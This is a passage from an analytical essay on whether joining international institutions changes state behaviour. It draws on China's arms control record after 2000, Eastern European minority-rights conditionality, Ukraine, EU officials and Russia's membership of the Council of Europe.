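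The 1997 promise on cruise missiles required China to give up more. No agreement that China had joined restricted its sales of C-801 and C-802 anti-ship missiles, and the firms that made them objected because they would lose revenue. The US Central Intelligence Agency reported the following year that China had apparently stopped the exports. A 1999 press report described a new contract to improve a different Iranian missile, so the promise may have been narrower than the Americans thought.

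These episodes show that a state outside an institution can change its conduct in return for something it wants. Membership may still have made a difference to nuclear exports, where China moved further than it did on missiles, but the two fields also differed in other ways. Medeiros points out that China's nuclear industry was small and centralized, while its aerospace industry was large and hard to control. Chinese strategists had also come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as dangerous, but did not put missiles in the same category. Any of these differences could have produced the gap even if membership had no effect.

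### One admission and one refusal

In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports. The suppliers group admitted China that May, but the missile regime did not.

The suppliers group forbids most nuclear exports to countries that, like Pakistan, do not place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. On May 5, three weeks before the group decided on China's membership, China signed a contract to build a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The rules exempted the contract because it predated China's membership. John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state, told Congress that membership would subject China's export policy to multilateral influence. This is the argument for admitting a laggard early. Members of Congress raised the usual objections that China might obstruct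 the group and that the United States would lose leverage.

China later built more reactors at Chashma, for a total of five. The United States accepts only the first two as consistent with China's commitments to the group, according to the Congressional Research Service. Membership therefore did not make China follow a rule that the other members considered central. China's reactor sales are much less dangerous than its earlier help with Pakistan's bomb, but that help had largely ended before China joined the group.

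The refusal did not produce a clear improvement either. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's government has stopped transferring complete missile systems, but that Chinese companies still supply missile programs in Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. The United States sanctioned one trader, Karl Lee, or his companies fourteen times between 2004 and 2014, by Kan's count. By 2006 several state-owned companies under sanctions had begun seeking American training in complying with export controls, which Kan takes as evidence that sanctions worked. But one of them, the arms maker NORINCO, was among three Chinese firms that tried to sell weapons to Libya in 2011 despite a UN embargo.

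### Did multilateral training make the bargains possible?

Constructivists, scholars who emphasize norms and identity, can accept all this and still argue that membership in international institutions mattered. On their account, American offers would have achieved little if China had lacked officials who understood the rules and colleagues who thought them legitimate. Multilateral forums produced both groups, and the United States then benefited.

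Medeiros partly agrees. He thinks support for the NPT grew in China as it took part in multilateral arms control, which helped American diplomacy achieve more on nuclear exports. He also credits the specialists with helping to write and carry out China's commitments, and he traces their growth mainly to those forums. Two incidents fit this view. In 1996 the Foreign Ministry had not known about the ring magnets. In early 1998, when the United States quietly raised a planned sale of nuclear-related chemicals to Iran, Chinese officials investigated and canceled it. By then China had written export rules and a larger arms control staff. But it had also just won the nuclear cooperation agreement and had good reason to avoid a scandal.

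The first bargain does not fit the constructivist account. China sent officials from its science commission and nuclear ministry to the talks in the early 1980s, but none of the Foreign Ministry's new disarmament specialists took part. China could promise safeguards without these specialists, though it had trouble keeping the promise.

The missile talks are a further problem for this account. By the late 1990s the Foreign Ministry's arms control department dealt with both missiles and nuclear weapons, yet China conceded much less on missiles. Some of the expertise on missile controls also came from the bargaining itself, since several aerospace organizations began to study the missile regime only after the United States imposed sanctions. The ministry could favor restraint without any change in its values because, as Gill and Medeiros point out, it gained little from arms sales and had to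 deal with the diplomatic damage.

The record supports a limited version of the constructivist reply. Multilateral experience probably made nuclear restraint easier to defend in Beijing and to carry out. But there is little evidence that it led China's leaders to make their promises of 1996 and 1997, which they made when they wanted to avoid sanctions or secure a successful summit.

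## Whether China's change lasted after 2000

If China's leaders had only adapted to incentives in the 1990s, they should have dropped their commitments once the benefits ran out. Their circumstances have changed since 2000. China is far richer, a new generation runs its diplomacy, and its relations with the United States are much worse.

Durability is still an imperfect test, because a government that has only adapted will also keep promises that require little of it, and one that believes in arms control may build weapons when it feels threatened. The best evidence comes from commitments China had growing reasons to abandon.

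### What China has kept

China's government gave its own account in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). It was the first white paper on arms control since 2005, according to Rust's analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025). The government's statements about its own motives are weak evidence, but outsiders can check many of the facts in the paper.

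The strongest evidence that China's change lasted is its record on chemical weapons. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and the Chinese government says no other member has received more. China joined the convention without any American reward or threat, and it has kept admitting inspectors for more than a quarter of a century. But it also benefits from the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China. Japan has missed four deadlines, and China uses the treaty to press for faster work. This benefit, and not only belief in the norm, could also explain why China has kept its commitment.

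China has also kept and extended its export controls. An Export Control Law now takes precedence over the separate rules of the 1990s, and new regulations on civilian goods with military uses took effect in December 2024. The restraint these laws require has lasted less well, since Chinese companies still supply foreign missile programs.

China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996. It has built stations to detect other countries' tests, and six of them have gained international certification since December 2016. The State Council Information Office lists the test ban treaty among those China has joined, but does not mention that China has never ratified it. China's failure to ratify is hard to interpret, because the United States has not ratified the treaty either and China could not bring it into force alone.

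The moratorium has lasted thirty years, but China has never had to keep it while another recognized nuclear power openly tested. That could change, because Peach (2026), a fellow at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that in October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear weapons testing. An American nuclear explosion would remove much of the disapproval that Johnston credits with restraining China in 1996. If China still didn't test, that would be better evidence that its aims had changed than its restraint over the previous thirty years.

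### The alleged test of 2020

The United States says China has already broken its moratorium with a nuclear explosion in June 2020 equivalent to ten tons of TNT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France once wanted the test ban to permit explosions thirty times that size, but a nuclear explosion of any size would violate the treaty.

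China's public position, stated in the white paper, is that it has always honored the moratorium. In July 2026, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, praised thirty years of restraint and reliability. American officials say the two governments have discussed the charge in private. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pushing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. CNN reported that China had proposed visits between weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association.

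Outsiders cannot yet settle the matter, because a small explosion in a large underground cavity sends weaker shocks through the surrounding rock and is hard to detect. On September 30, 2026, the US agency that maintains the country's warheads set off conventional explosives underground. Officials said the aim was to get better at detecting small nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) connects the experiment with the kind of test that China allegedly conducts.

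The United States, which made the charge, also has an interest in the answer, because a government that wants to test again has reason to say that others already do. When the US mission to the UN announced an event about the charge in October 2026, it called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". In *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a commentary from a German research institute, Rombach and Wirth treat the charge as unconfirmed.

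If the charge is true, China broke its promise only where others could not see, as a state would if it had conformed for approval without believing in the ban. If the charge is false, China has apparently gone thirty years without the tests its weapons scientists once wanted.

### More warheads and few talks

*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. Peach reports that analysts expect 1,000 by 2030. Commercial satellites have photographed three fields with 320 silos for long-range missiles. China's force is still much smaller than its rivals'. According to *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust 2025), China had only 24 warheads deployed in 2025, while the last treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each of them 1,550.

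China has never accepted a numerical limit, so this growth doesn't break one. The growth is harder to reconcile with the government's claim that it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires. That claim makes sense only if the minimum rises with American defenses. In the white paper, the government condemns Golden Dome, the American missile defense program, and lists the ability to penetrate defenses among its goals. As in the 1990s, China seems to want a force that can survive an attack and strike back, but it seems to think this now requires more missiles.

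China's terms for joining disarmament talks have hardly changed either. By 1988 it was asking the superpowers to make "drastic" or "substantial" cuts first. In 2025, after China had spent forty-five years in the Conference on Disarmament, its State Council Information Office asked the countries with the largest arsenals for "drastic and substantive reductions". This is some of the clearest evidence that long membership did not change a central Chinese aim.

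China has taken part in some nuclear discussions. The five recognized nuclear powers hold occasional talks on their nuclear policies, and they met again in October 2026. China coordinated these talks from August 2024 to August 2025. In September 2024 it notified other countries before launching a long-range missile into the Pacific. But by Rust's account, its last government-level arms control talks with the United States before the recent private contacts were in 2023. The Chinese government says that openness should be voluntary and that openness about intentions matters most. China took much the same position in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where it accepted declarations and resisted intrusive measures.

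### Wu Riqiang's account of a Chinese tradition

Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces this conduct to China's history as the weaker side in every nuclear relationship that mattered to it. He argues this in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, a 2025 article in *International Security*, and in the shorter essay that gives the warhead estimates.

Wu writes that classical arms control theory came out of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow each feared a surprise attack, and that fear alone might have tempted either to strike first. Hotlines, notice of missile launches and regular talks benefited both by helping each see that no attack was coming.

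The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969. In 1963 the existing nuclear powers tried to bring China into their partial test ban before China had tested a bomb. Rust recounts that China's government called the treaty a "big fraud". Chinese officials came to expect that the superpowers would test as much as they needed and then write rules to stop everyone else. In Wu's view, the 1996 test ban confirmed this expectation because it locked in China's large disadvantage in testing.

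This history produced a tradition in which arms control policy mainly serves to protect China's military modernization. Secrecy and building a force that can retaliate both take priority over reassuring other countries. A data exchange that reassured Washington and Moscow might have made China less safe by helping an enemy find its missiles. Rust summarizes a related Chinese argument, that a country which has promised never to use nuclear weapons first has little to gain from most measures to reduce nuclear risk.

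Wu writes that China still needs to revise its core beliefs and stop seeing arms control mainly as a way to hold it back. This is evidence against the view that contact had already changed how China sees nuclear arms control, but it does not contradict Johnston's findings. His main example of persuasion was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which did not negotiate over nuclear forces. He explained China's signing of the test ban by social influence, which requires no change of belief, so the old beliefs could survive. His evidence also stops in 2000, before the present buildup.

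Wu's account doesn't fully explain why China signed a treaty that, in Wu's words, had the effect of "locking China's nuclear weapons program at a low technical level". A government whose main aim was to protect modernization should have refused. Something like Johnston's account, in which China cared about its standing, helps explain why it signed.

They differ more over what foreign criticism can do. Wu thinks shaming China confirms its belief that arms control is a political weapon, and he points out that the first Trump administration tried shaming in 2020 without success. The critic in 2020 was China's main rival, which had a far larger arsenal, whereas the critics in 1996 included many developing countries, and China was then the only state still testing. The two results are compatible if Chinese leaders care who is criticizing them and how isolated China is.

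Wu still expects Chinese officials to learn from contact, slowly and indirectly. Since the mid-1980s, unofficial and semi-official dialogues have trained young Chinese scholars. The semi-official meetings, which government staff attend in a private capacity, let officers from China's missile force watch international nuclear discussions. The Pentagon stopped supporting those meetings in 2019. These dialogues require no membership, so they support the case for contact more than the case for early admission.

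He also suggests that China will reassure others more readily once it is confident its forces would survive an attack, and he asks the United States to show restraint in the meantime. That advice suits Beijing, though Wu also criticizes what he calls Chinese dogmas. Rust sees hints in the white paper that China may be growing more open to voluntary measures. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) finds the old tradition in the same document. So far the tradition explains more of China's policy, because the government still rejects any general obligation to be open about its forces.

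### Did engagement with China fail?

By the late 2010s, many American officials and scholars in both parties had concluded that engagement with China had failed. This policy, pursued mainly from the Clinton administration on, aimed to draw China into trade and international institutions. Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, divides the critics' argument into three claims: that engagement was supposed to make China support an American-led order and did not, that it was supposed to liberalize Chinese politics and did not, and that the United States would now be better off if it had never tried engagement.

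In response to the first claim, Johnston argues that there is no single order for China to accept or reject. China strongly supports rules that protect sovereignty and territory, and it opposes rules on political rights, often by appealing to sovereignty. Its record on trade is mixed. China's tariffs dropped sharply after it joined the World Trade Organization, but it still breaks the organization's rules in other ways, including technology theft and weak protection of intellectual property.

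In 1997 President Clinton named six areas in which engagement should draw China into international arrangements: security partnerships, trade, arms control, terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds more Chinese support for existing rules in every area except human rights. For arms control, however, he asks only whether China supports the agreements it has joined as much as it did in 1997. China can pass that test while its arsenal doubles, because no agreement it has joined limits the number of its warheads.

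Domestic politics may explain why China accepts some rules and resists others. *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (2021) proposes that the difference depends on how central an issue is to the regime and how much domestic interests differ over it. Political rights directly threaten the Communist Party's hold on power in a way that chemical plant inspections do not.

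On the second claim, Johnston quotes the officials who made the policy. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, said in 1997 that progress on rights would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said bringing China into the World Trade Organization was not in itself a human rights policy. They expected trade to make Chinese society more liberal but thought the government would change only under further pressure.

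One of Johnston's own quotations fits this account less well. In early 1997, Clinton said that economic change would increase "the spirit of liberty" in China, compared this to the fall of the Berlin Wall, and added, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston takes him to mean that pressure for liberalization would grow, not that China would become a democracy. That reading is possible, but many listeners must have heard a promise. Johnston deliberately studies only the executive branch, because his opponents attack a government strategy. His evidence therefore doesn't cover what business leaders or journalists told the public.

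The third claim depends on what would have happened without engagement. Critics assume that the United States would have started containing China two decades earlier and would be safer now. Johnston suggests that an isolated China might instead have armed itself faster, helped North Korea and Iran with their nuclear programs, and worked to undermine governments friendly to Washington. He is right that the critics need to show why their version is more likely.

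But engagement's defenders lack a counterfactual too. Johnston writes only that engagement has been "associated with" greater Chinese support for international rules. China wanted foreign markets and investment anyway, and might have accepted many of the same rules under a colder American policy. Engagement also combined trade, summits and membership in institutions, so even a clear finding about the whole policy would not isolate the effect of membership.

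### When a newcomer changes the institution

States can also influence the institutions they join. In *Pathways to socialisation*, Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan (2022) object that most research treats socialization as something powerful states teach weaker ones. They describe "competitive socialisation", in which a state thoroughly learns its rivals' norms to compete with them. After 1868, for example, Japan's leaders studied Western law, politics and military methods largely to protect Japan from the West.

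Kobayashi and colleagues see the same process in China's approach to United Nations peacekeeping, which moved from rejection to passive acceptance and then to active learning. They argue that rivalry can change a state deeply without giving it a sense of belonging to the group. Checkel's conditions for persuasion, by contrast, include a speaker from a group the listener belongs to or wants to join. If Kobayashi and colleagues are right, a suspicious newcomer may absorb more than Checkel would expect. It will also become better at challenging the older members, as Chinese diplomats did when they campaigned against American missile defenses.

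In competitive socialization the newcomer accepts the existing rules, but China now also proposes its own. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes a shift since 1995 in how Beijing presents its role in arms control, as its agenda has spread to new fields. In the 2025 white paper, the government promotes Chinese proposals on space weapons, data security and the internet, and says groups of like-minded countries should not write the rules for everyone.

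*Polarizing the United Nations*, a working paper by the political scientist Rachel Hulvey (2023), examines the internet proposals and asks whether China has persuaded other governments that states should control the internet within their borders. Groups of 15 to 25 government experts had drafted the UN's guidance on how states should behave in cyberspace. China and its partners proposed a working group open to every member state, with only a minor role for companies and campaigners.

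Hulvey first examined the vote that created the group. Democracies and countries that usually vote with the United States tended to oppose it, while other states tended to support it. The pattern held when she accounted for Chinese investment and trade agreements. Material interests probably mattered too, since poorer countries were more likely to vote yes, and in most of her models, so were countries near the routes of China's Belt and Road infrastructure program. Other governments also backed the proposal, so a yes vote did not necessarily mean support for China's ideas.

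She then measured how positions moved during the talks. The UN publishes video of the meetings but no transcripts, so she transcribed 1,622 speeches with speech recognition software. She used a program called Wordscores to compare each one with speeches by China and the European Union. The program scores each word from 0, if only the EU uses it, to 1, if only China does. If "sovereignty" made up three times as large a share of China's words as of the EU's, it would score 0.75. A speech's score is the average for all its words.

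The speeches of authoritarian and liberal governments moved apart on both international law and norms of conduct. If China had been persuading its opponents, their speeches should have moved toward China's. Authoritarian governments increasingly asked for binding rules that protect the rights of states, while liberal governments answered that existing law and voluntary norms were enough. The method measures vocabulary, so a delegate who attacked China's idea of sovereignty at length could seem to move toward it. Hulvey also read the debates, and the arguments she quotes show the same split.

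Finally, Hulvey surveyed 212 diplomats, 141 from democracies and 71 from authoritarian states, to find out whether liberal governments disliked the message or the country promoting it. She recruited them through LinkedIn advertisements and varied how she presented a proposal for new international law on emerging technologies. She concludes that China's image put off the diplomats from democracies more than the appeal to sovereignty did. Diplomats from authoritarian states supported the proposal with or without China's name on it. The sample is small, especially the group from authoritarian states, and diplomats who answer an online advertisement may not be typical of their ministries.

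Hulvey defines persuasion as closing the gap between opposing preferences. By that definition China failed, because it had not won liberal states over to binding rules by the end of the debates Hulvey studied. China still got the forum it wanted, because a majority of UN members voted for it and liberal states were too few to stop it.

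## Entry conditions and persuasion compared in Eastern Europe

The forums that mattered most admitted China without requiring reforms first, so its record can't show what would have happened if they had. Eastern Europe in the 1990s allows a closer comparison. Three European organizations wanted the region's new democracies to treat ethnic minorities better. Sometimes they only advised and criticized, and at other times they told the same governments that they could not join without changing a particular law.

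The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) was open to every state in the region. The Council of Europe set conditions but applied them unevenly, and the EU was the strictest of the three. The countries in the comparison had belonged to the OSCE since independence or earlier, so its dealings with them also show what a body that is easy to join can achieve by talking to its members.

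### Sixty-four cases in four countries

In *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, Kelley (2004) studied laws affecting Russian speakers in Latvia and Estonia and ethnic Hungarians in Slovakia and Romania. She divided the years from 1991 to 1999 into sixty-four cases, each covering one issue under one government, and interviewed seventy-six officials, politicians and experts. She coded each outcome as compatible, partly compatible or incompatible with international standards and the organizations' demands.

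Kelley counted a case as conditionality only if an organization had explicitly tied the change to membership. She grouped persuasion and social influence together because she was studying what governments did, not whether they believed in it.

| What the organizations did | Compatible | Partly compatible | Not compatible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Persuasion or social influence only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
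| The same, plus a membership condition | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

Governments fully met the standard in about three-quarters of the cases with a membership condition and in 8 percent of those with persuasion or social influence alone. The organizations always combined conditions with attempts to persuade, so the figures can't show what conditions would achieve on their own. Kelley concludes that conditions gave governments the motive to act, while advisers helped them work out what to put in the law.

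Some disputes went through both stages. From 1992 European officials urged Estonia to make citizenship available to stateless children, most of whose parents had been Soviet citizens. Max van der Stoel, the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities, repeated the advice in April 1997, and the prime minister refused to change the principles of the law. In July the EU raised the issue in its report on Estonia's readiness to join. That December, days before EU leaders chose which countries to start negotiating with, the government took up amendments to the law. Parliament passed them a year later, after another critical EU report. One member told Kelley that she changed her vote because of the link to EU membership.

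Kelley thinks it unlikely that six years of argument were about to succeed without the EU's condition, because Estonia's concessions closely followed the EU's calendar and because persuasion in other disputes had failed for several years until an organization added a condition. Because the organizations chose where to set conditions, they could have biased the results by picking easy cases. But they tended to get involved where domestic opposition was strong, which should have made success less likely.

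Entry conditions failed several times under Vladimír Mečiar, Slovakia's prime minister for much of the 1990s. He refused to allow bilingual school certificates and insisted on changing the election laws. Like Myanmar's generals, he would have risked his own power by giving way on elections, and the prospect of EU membership for his country did not outweigh that risk.

### When opponents had the votes

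Persuasion did worst where powerful groups at home opposed the change. Kelley judged the strength of the opposition in each case from party documents, parliamentary debates, news reports and interviews. Against strong opposition, organizations won three partial changes and no full ones in the fifteen cases where they used only persuasion or social influence. In the twelve cases where they set a membership condition, they won seven full changes and two partial ones. In her statistical model, the chance of a fully compatible law under strong opposition is 3 percent without a condition and 57 percent with one.

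In the model, persuasion also has a 74 percent chance of full success where opposition was weak, but that estimate is based on five cases at most. Among cases without strong opposition, there was some improvement in four of the ten where organizations used persuasion alone, and in four of the fourteen where no organization was involved. Kelley therefore has good evidence that persuasion fails against strong opposition, but much weaker evidence that it succeeds against weak opposition.

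Her explanation is that a visiting diplomat may convince a few politicians, but a law needs a majority. A membership condition gives opponents a reason to vote for a law they still dislike, and a way to justify that vote to their constituents. Some people she interviewed said politicians listened politely to van der Stoel, then mocked his suggestions after he left.

Kelley measured legislation, so she could have missed changes of mind that had not yet produced a law. Advice may be enough for governments that already accept the aim but don't know how to write the rules. UN and OSCE staff helped the Baltic states simplify their citizenship tests in this way. A laggard whose ruling coalition depends on opponents of the standard may need more than advice.

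### Ukraine's newcomers and Germany's veterans

Persuading a few people can matter more in a country where few people make the decisions. Some Ukrainian nationalists wanted to define citizenship by ethnicity, but Ukraine adopted a civic definition, which does not depend on ethnic origin, and gave minorities broad cultural rights. Checkel attributes this largely to persuasion by experts from the Council of Europe.

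In June 1993 Ukraine created a commission on joining the Council. The commission met out of public view over two years, and its head, Boris Tarasyuk, was a deputy foreign minister without firm views on the subject. Petro Chaliy, a former academic, ran the citizenship department in the president's administration, where much of the power lay. When Checkel asked participants to describe their dealings with the Council's staff, most described them as persuasion rather than bargaining. Chaliy had given much the same account in articles published in Ukraine, which makes it less likely that he was just telling Checkel, a foreign scholar, what Checkel wanted to hear.

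Germany had belonged to the Council for more than forty years, and its citizenship law dated from 1913. The Council had begun to make dual citizenship easier, but Germany still required immigrants to give up their old nationality. Campaigners in Berlin gathered more than a million signatures for a change and pointed out that Germany's policy differed from other countries'. The leader of a Turkish organization was thrilled when Checkel showed him a draft of the Council's new treaty, because it gave him "additional ammunition". But Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against dual citizenship in late 1997. In 1999 a new government allowed it for a limited period, and Checkel suspects that the change of government and generation would have produced a similar law without the Council.

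The comparison supports Checkel's view that people with few settled beliefs are easier to persuade. It gives less support to early admission, because the Ukrainians changed their minds while their country was still an applicant, before it joined in November 1995. Decades of membership had also done little to change the minds of Germany's older leaders.

Ukraine's officials also had a reason to agree with the Council, since they were preparing an application to join it. Checkel replies that much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, before Ukraine decided to seek closer ties with the West. But the government already had a commission on joining the Council, so it evidently wanted membership by then. Ukraine's parliament also passed its law on minorities in June 1992, a year before the commission existed, so the commission's discussions can explain only later changes, such as the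 constitution of 1996.

By the late 1990s Ukraine was failing to meet the Council's standards on the Crimean Tatars, the Russian language, prisons and the death penalty. Checkel thinks the officials still held their new beliefs but had not set up the means to carry them out. They had been able to rewrite policy because they were insulated from the public, which also meant that nobody was pressing them to put the new policy into practice.

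### Do years in Brussels change officials?

If long contact changes people's loyalties, the effect should be easiest to find at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Its career staff must serve the EU as a whole and may not take instructions from their home governments. Hooghe (2005) chose the Commission for that reason in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*. She analyzed 198 questionnaires from its most senior officials, collected in two rounds around 1996 and 2002. One of her measures was how far they thought EU institutions should take precedence over member states, on a scale from 1 to 7.

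Each additional year at the Commission was associated with an increase of 0.014 points, so an official would need seventy-one years to move one point. Officials' views depended more on whether they came from a federal country, their party ideology, and how long they had worked for their own government. They were more pro-European than national elites, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with working at the Commission.

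Among the seventy-eight officials who had joined before the age of thirty, however, support rose by 0.077 points a year, or one point in thirteen years. This fits Checkel's condition about settled beliefs, since young recruits have fewer of them. But his condition about new and uncertain situations suggests that people should change fastest in their first years on the job, and Hooghe found no sign of this. Her surveys also mostly compare people with different lengths of service instead of following the same people over time. If those who disliked the Commission's outlook tended to leave, she may have overestimated even this small effect.

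National officials who negotiate in EU working groups are more like the delegates to an international body. In *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, Beyers (2002) found that more exposure to European meetings did not make these officials more likely to see their role as serving Europe as a whole, and that their experiences at home mattered more.

These studies weaken the assumption that attendance gradually changes delegates' minds, although delegates can accept a rule without becoming loyal to the institution behind it. An institution that wants to change minds would do better to reach people early in their careers, but governments that send senior diplomats may not allow this.

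### Joining the Council of Europe on a promise

The Council of Europe made some applicants, including Latvia, change their laws before joining and accepted promises from others. When Latvia became independent in 1991, about 700,000 residents, mostly Russian speakers, had no citizenship. In June 1994 its parliament passed a law that would have let only about 2,000 people a year become citizens. The Council had warned that it would not admit Latvia with such a quota. The prime minister asked the president to send the law back, parliament removed the quota within weeks, and the Council recommended Latvia for membership.

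Before Romania joined the Council in 1993, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, asked it to pass a law on minorities as soon as possible. The government kept promising one. In January 1995 it formalized a coalition with three nationalist parties, and the law then had no chance of passing. Some of its provisions passed in other laws after the president left office.

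Kelley uses both cases, and together they suggest that requiring change before admission works better than accepting a promise of it. The two governments faced different demands and different coalitions, so the timing of admission may not fully explain the difference. Latvia's later conduct is stronger evidence. By admitting Latvia, the Council had already given its best reward, and European organizations then spent several years asking for further changes to the citizenship law without success. Latvia gave way in 1998, when the EU made the changes a condition of EU membership.

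### Russia's entry in 1996

Russia was the largest laggard the Council admitted. In October 1994 a panel of European jurists, working for the Parliamentary Assembly, concluded that Russia's legal order did not meet the Council's standards. The Assembly suspended Russia's application in February 1995 because of the war in Chechnya. It resumed the process that September and voted 164 to 35 for admission in January 1996, although the war was still going on. Russia joined on February 28.

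Supporters openly accepted that Russia fell short. They argued that integration would do more good than isolation, and that a refusal would strengthen communists and nationalists before the presidential election in June. Membership would also let Russians take their complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Opponents thought the Council was giving up its standards for political reasons. Russia accepted a long list of commitments, including these:

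| Promise | Deadline | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify the European Convention on Human Rights | One year | Ratified it in May 1998 |
| Stop executions | Immediately | Continued them for several months, then stopped |
| Ratify the protocol abolishing the death penalty | Three years | Signed it in 1997 but never ratified it |
| Move prisons from the Interior Ministry to the Justice Ministry | As soon as possible | Did so in 1998 |
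| Take pretrial jails away from the security service | One year | Did so about ten years later |
| Withdraw its troops from Moldova | October 1997 | Never completed the withdrawal |

Russia had also promised to settle disputes peacefully, but it began a second war in Chechnya in 1999, fought Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014. Roughly speaking, it kept its promises to reorganize its legal system, though often late, and broke those that would have limited its use of force.

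This record is better than Romania's on minorities, but it doesn't show that waiting would have worked. In 1997 the Council suspended Belarus's special guest status, and the next year it froze the country's application. Kelley finds that neither step had much effect on the government's conduct. Belarus went on executing prisoners after Russia had stopped. Comparing two countries can't prove that membership made the difference, since Russia's president and courts had their own views on the death penalty. But an institution gains little influence by excluding a government that is willing to stay out.

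### The human rights court as a constraint

Once Russia had ratified the convention, anyone who failed to get justice in its courts could complain to the court in Strasbourg, whose judgments were binding. The first judgment against Russia, in 2002, concerned Anatoly Burdov, who had worked on the cleanup after the Chernobyl accident. He had won compensation in Russian courts, but the state had not paid him on time. Many other Russians had the same problem. In 2009 the Strasbourg court ordered Russia to create a general remedy, and the next year Russia passed a law that let people claim compensation for such delays.

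By the end of 2021 the court had issued about 3,000 judgments against Russia, nearly all of which found at least one violation. For many years the government usually paid the compensation, but it was much less willing to prosecute its own soldiers and police for killings and disappearances in Chechnya.

Paying compensation under a binding order is compliance under constraint, not socialization, and we cannot infer from it what officials believed. Membership also changed Russian politics from below, because lawyers and human rights groups could now win cases abroad that they had lost at home, but this was not socialization either.

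The best evidence for socialization concerns Russia's judges. In 2003 the Supreme Court told lower courts to take account of the European Court of Human Rights' case law. In 2009 the Constitutional Court extended a ban on death sentences, partly because Russia had signed the protocol against them, even though parliament had declined to ratify it. No foreign court had ordered the extension. The judges may have come to see the rule as right, or they may have been protecting Russia's standing while its leaders wanted good relations with Europe.

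In 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country could refuse to carry out Strasbourg judgments that conflicted with its constitution. Two years later it allowed the government to refuse to pay about €1.9 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The 2015 ruling gave the government a way to refuse when obeying became expensive, although a court that had absorbed the convention's norms might still have objected to particular judgments.

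The Council expelled Russia on March 16, 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June, Russia passed a law ending the enforcement of any Strasbourg judgment that took effect after March 15. In 2025 it let the security service run its own jails again and withdrew from the Council's convention against torture, which had allowed foreign inspectors into its prisons. These reversals suggest that much of Russia's earlier compliance came from constraint, but they don't prove it, because the wartime government was becoming more repressive for other reasons too. The halt to executions continued through the first years after the expulsion, which makes it the best candidate for a lasting change.

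For about twenty years, early admission gave Russians a remedy they would otherwise have lacked, though it didn't make their government support the Council's norms. The remedy depended on a court that already existed and that every new member had to accept. In her 2010 review of regional organizations, Kelley observed that no body with low entry requirements had built a really effective court of its own. Founders who admit laggards in the hope of constraining them later would need to establish the inspectors or judges before the laggards have a vote.

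### Before or after entry

The same review compares the tools that organizations can use before and after admitting a state. Kelley reports that, on at least some issues, states were less likely to carry out a reform if they were admitted first. Her evidence comes from her own earlier research, and she notes that nobody had systematically compared what the Council of Europe demanded before entry with what it expected afterward.

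Kelley judges that the tools available before entry generally worked better. The EU could divide the path to membership into stages, publish a report on each candidate every year and withhold the next stage from those that fell behind. Greece, already a member, took well over a decade to adapt to the rules of the EU's single market. The Eastern European candidates started from a lower point and had to adapt in less than ten years, before they could join. Kelley also draws on a formal model of gradual enlargement, in which clubs that start small reach deeper agreements.

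Most of this evidence comes from the EU, which offered poor neighbors access to a rich market. The Council of Europe had less to offer, but membership was attractive partly because no state had ever joined the EU without joining the Council first. That gave Latvia a strong reason to satisfy the Council. Russia was not seeking EU membership, so the Council had less influence over it before and after 1996. Conditions can also fail if applicants stop believing they will get in, as Kelley thinks may have happened at times with Turkey.

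She makes an exception for security. The conference that later became the OSCE brought Cold War enemies together in 1975 to reduce the danger between them. Strict entry conditions would have excluded the states it needed. NATO's enlargement, by contrast, increased trust with the new members but also hostility with Russia, which remained outside. An open body may therefore do better when its purpose is reconciliation, even if it is worse at changing its members' laws.

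As of 2010, no study had directly compared how well open bodies and clubs socialize their members, and there still seems to be none. One reason, according to Kelley, is that the two kinds of organization differ in too many other ways. A good study would need a single organization that asked similar states for the same reform, some before entry and others after. The Council of Europe's admissions in the 1990s come close, but the Council did not choose at random which states to admit before they reformed. It took the greatest risk on Russia, whose size made it the hardest state to exclude or discipline.

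## Statistical evidence that membership changes states, and the problem of selection

Russia, Romania and China each had peculiarities that could explain what happened after they joined. Other researchers have compared dozens of countries over several decades, and they often find that states in the same organizations become more alike. But states also tend to join organizations whose members they already resemble, and studying more countries does not solve that problem.

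### Shared memberships and growing similarity

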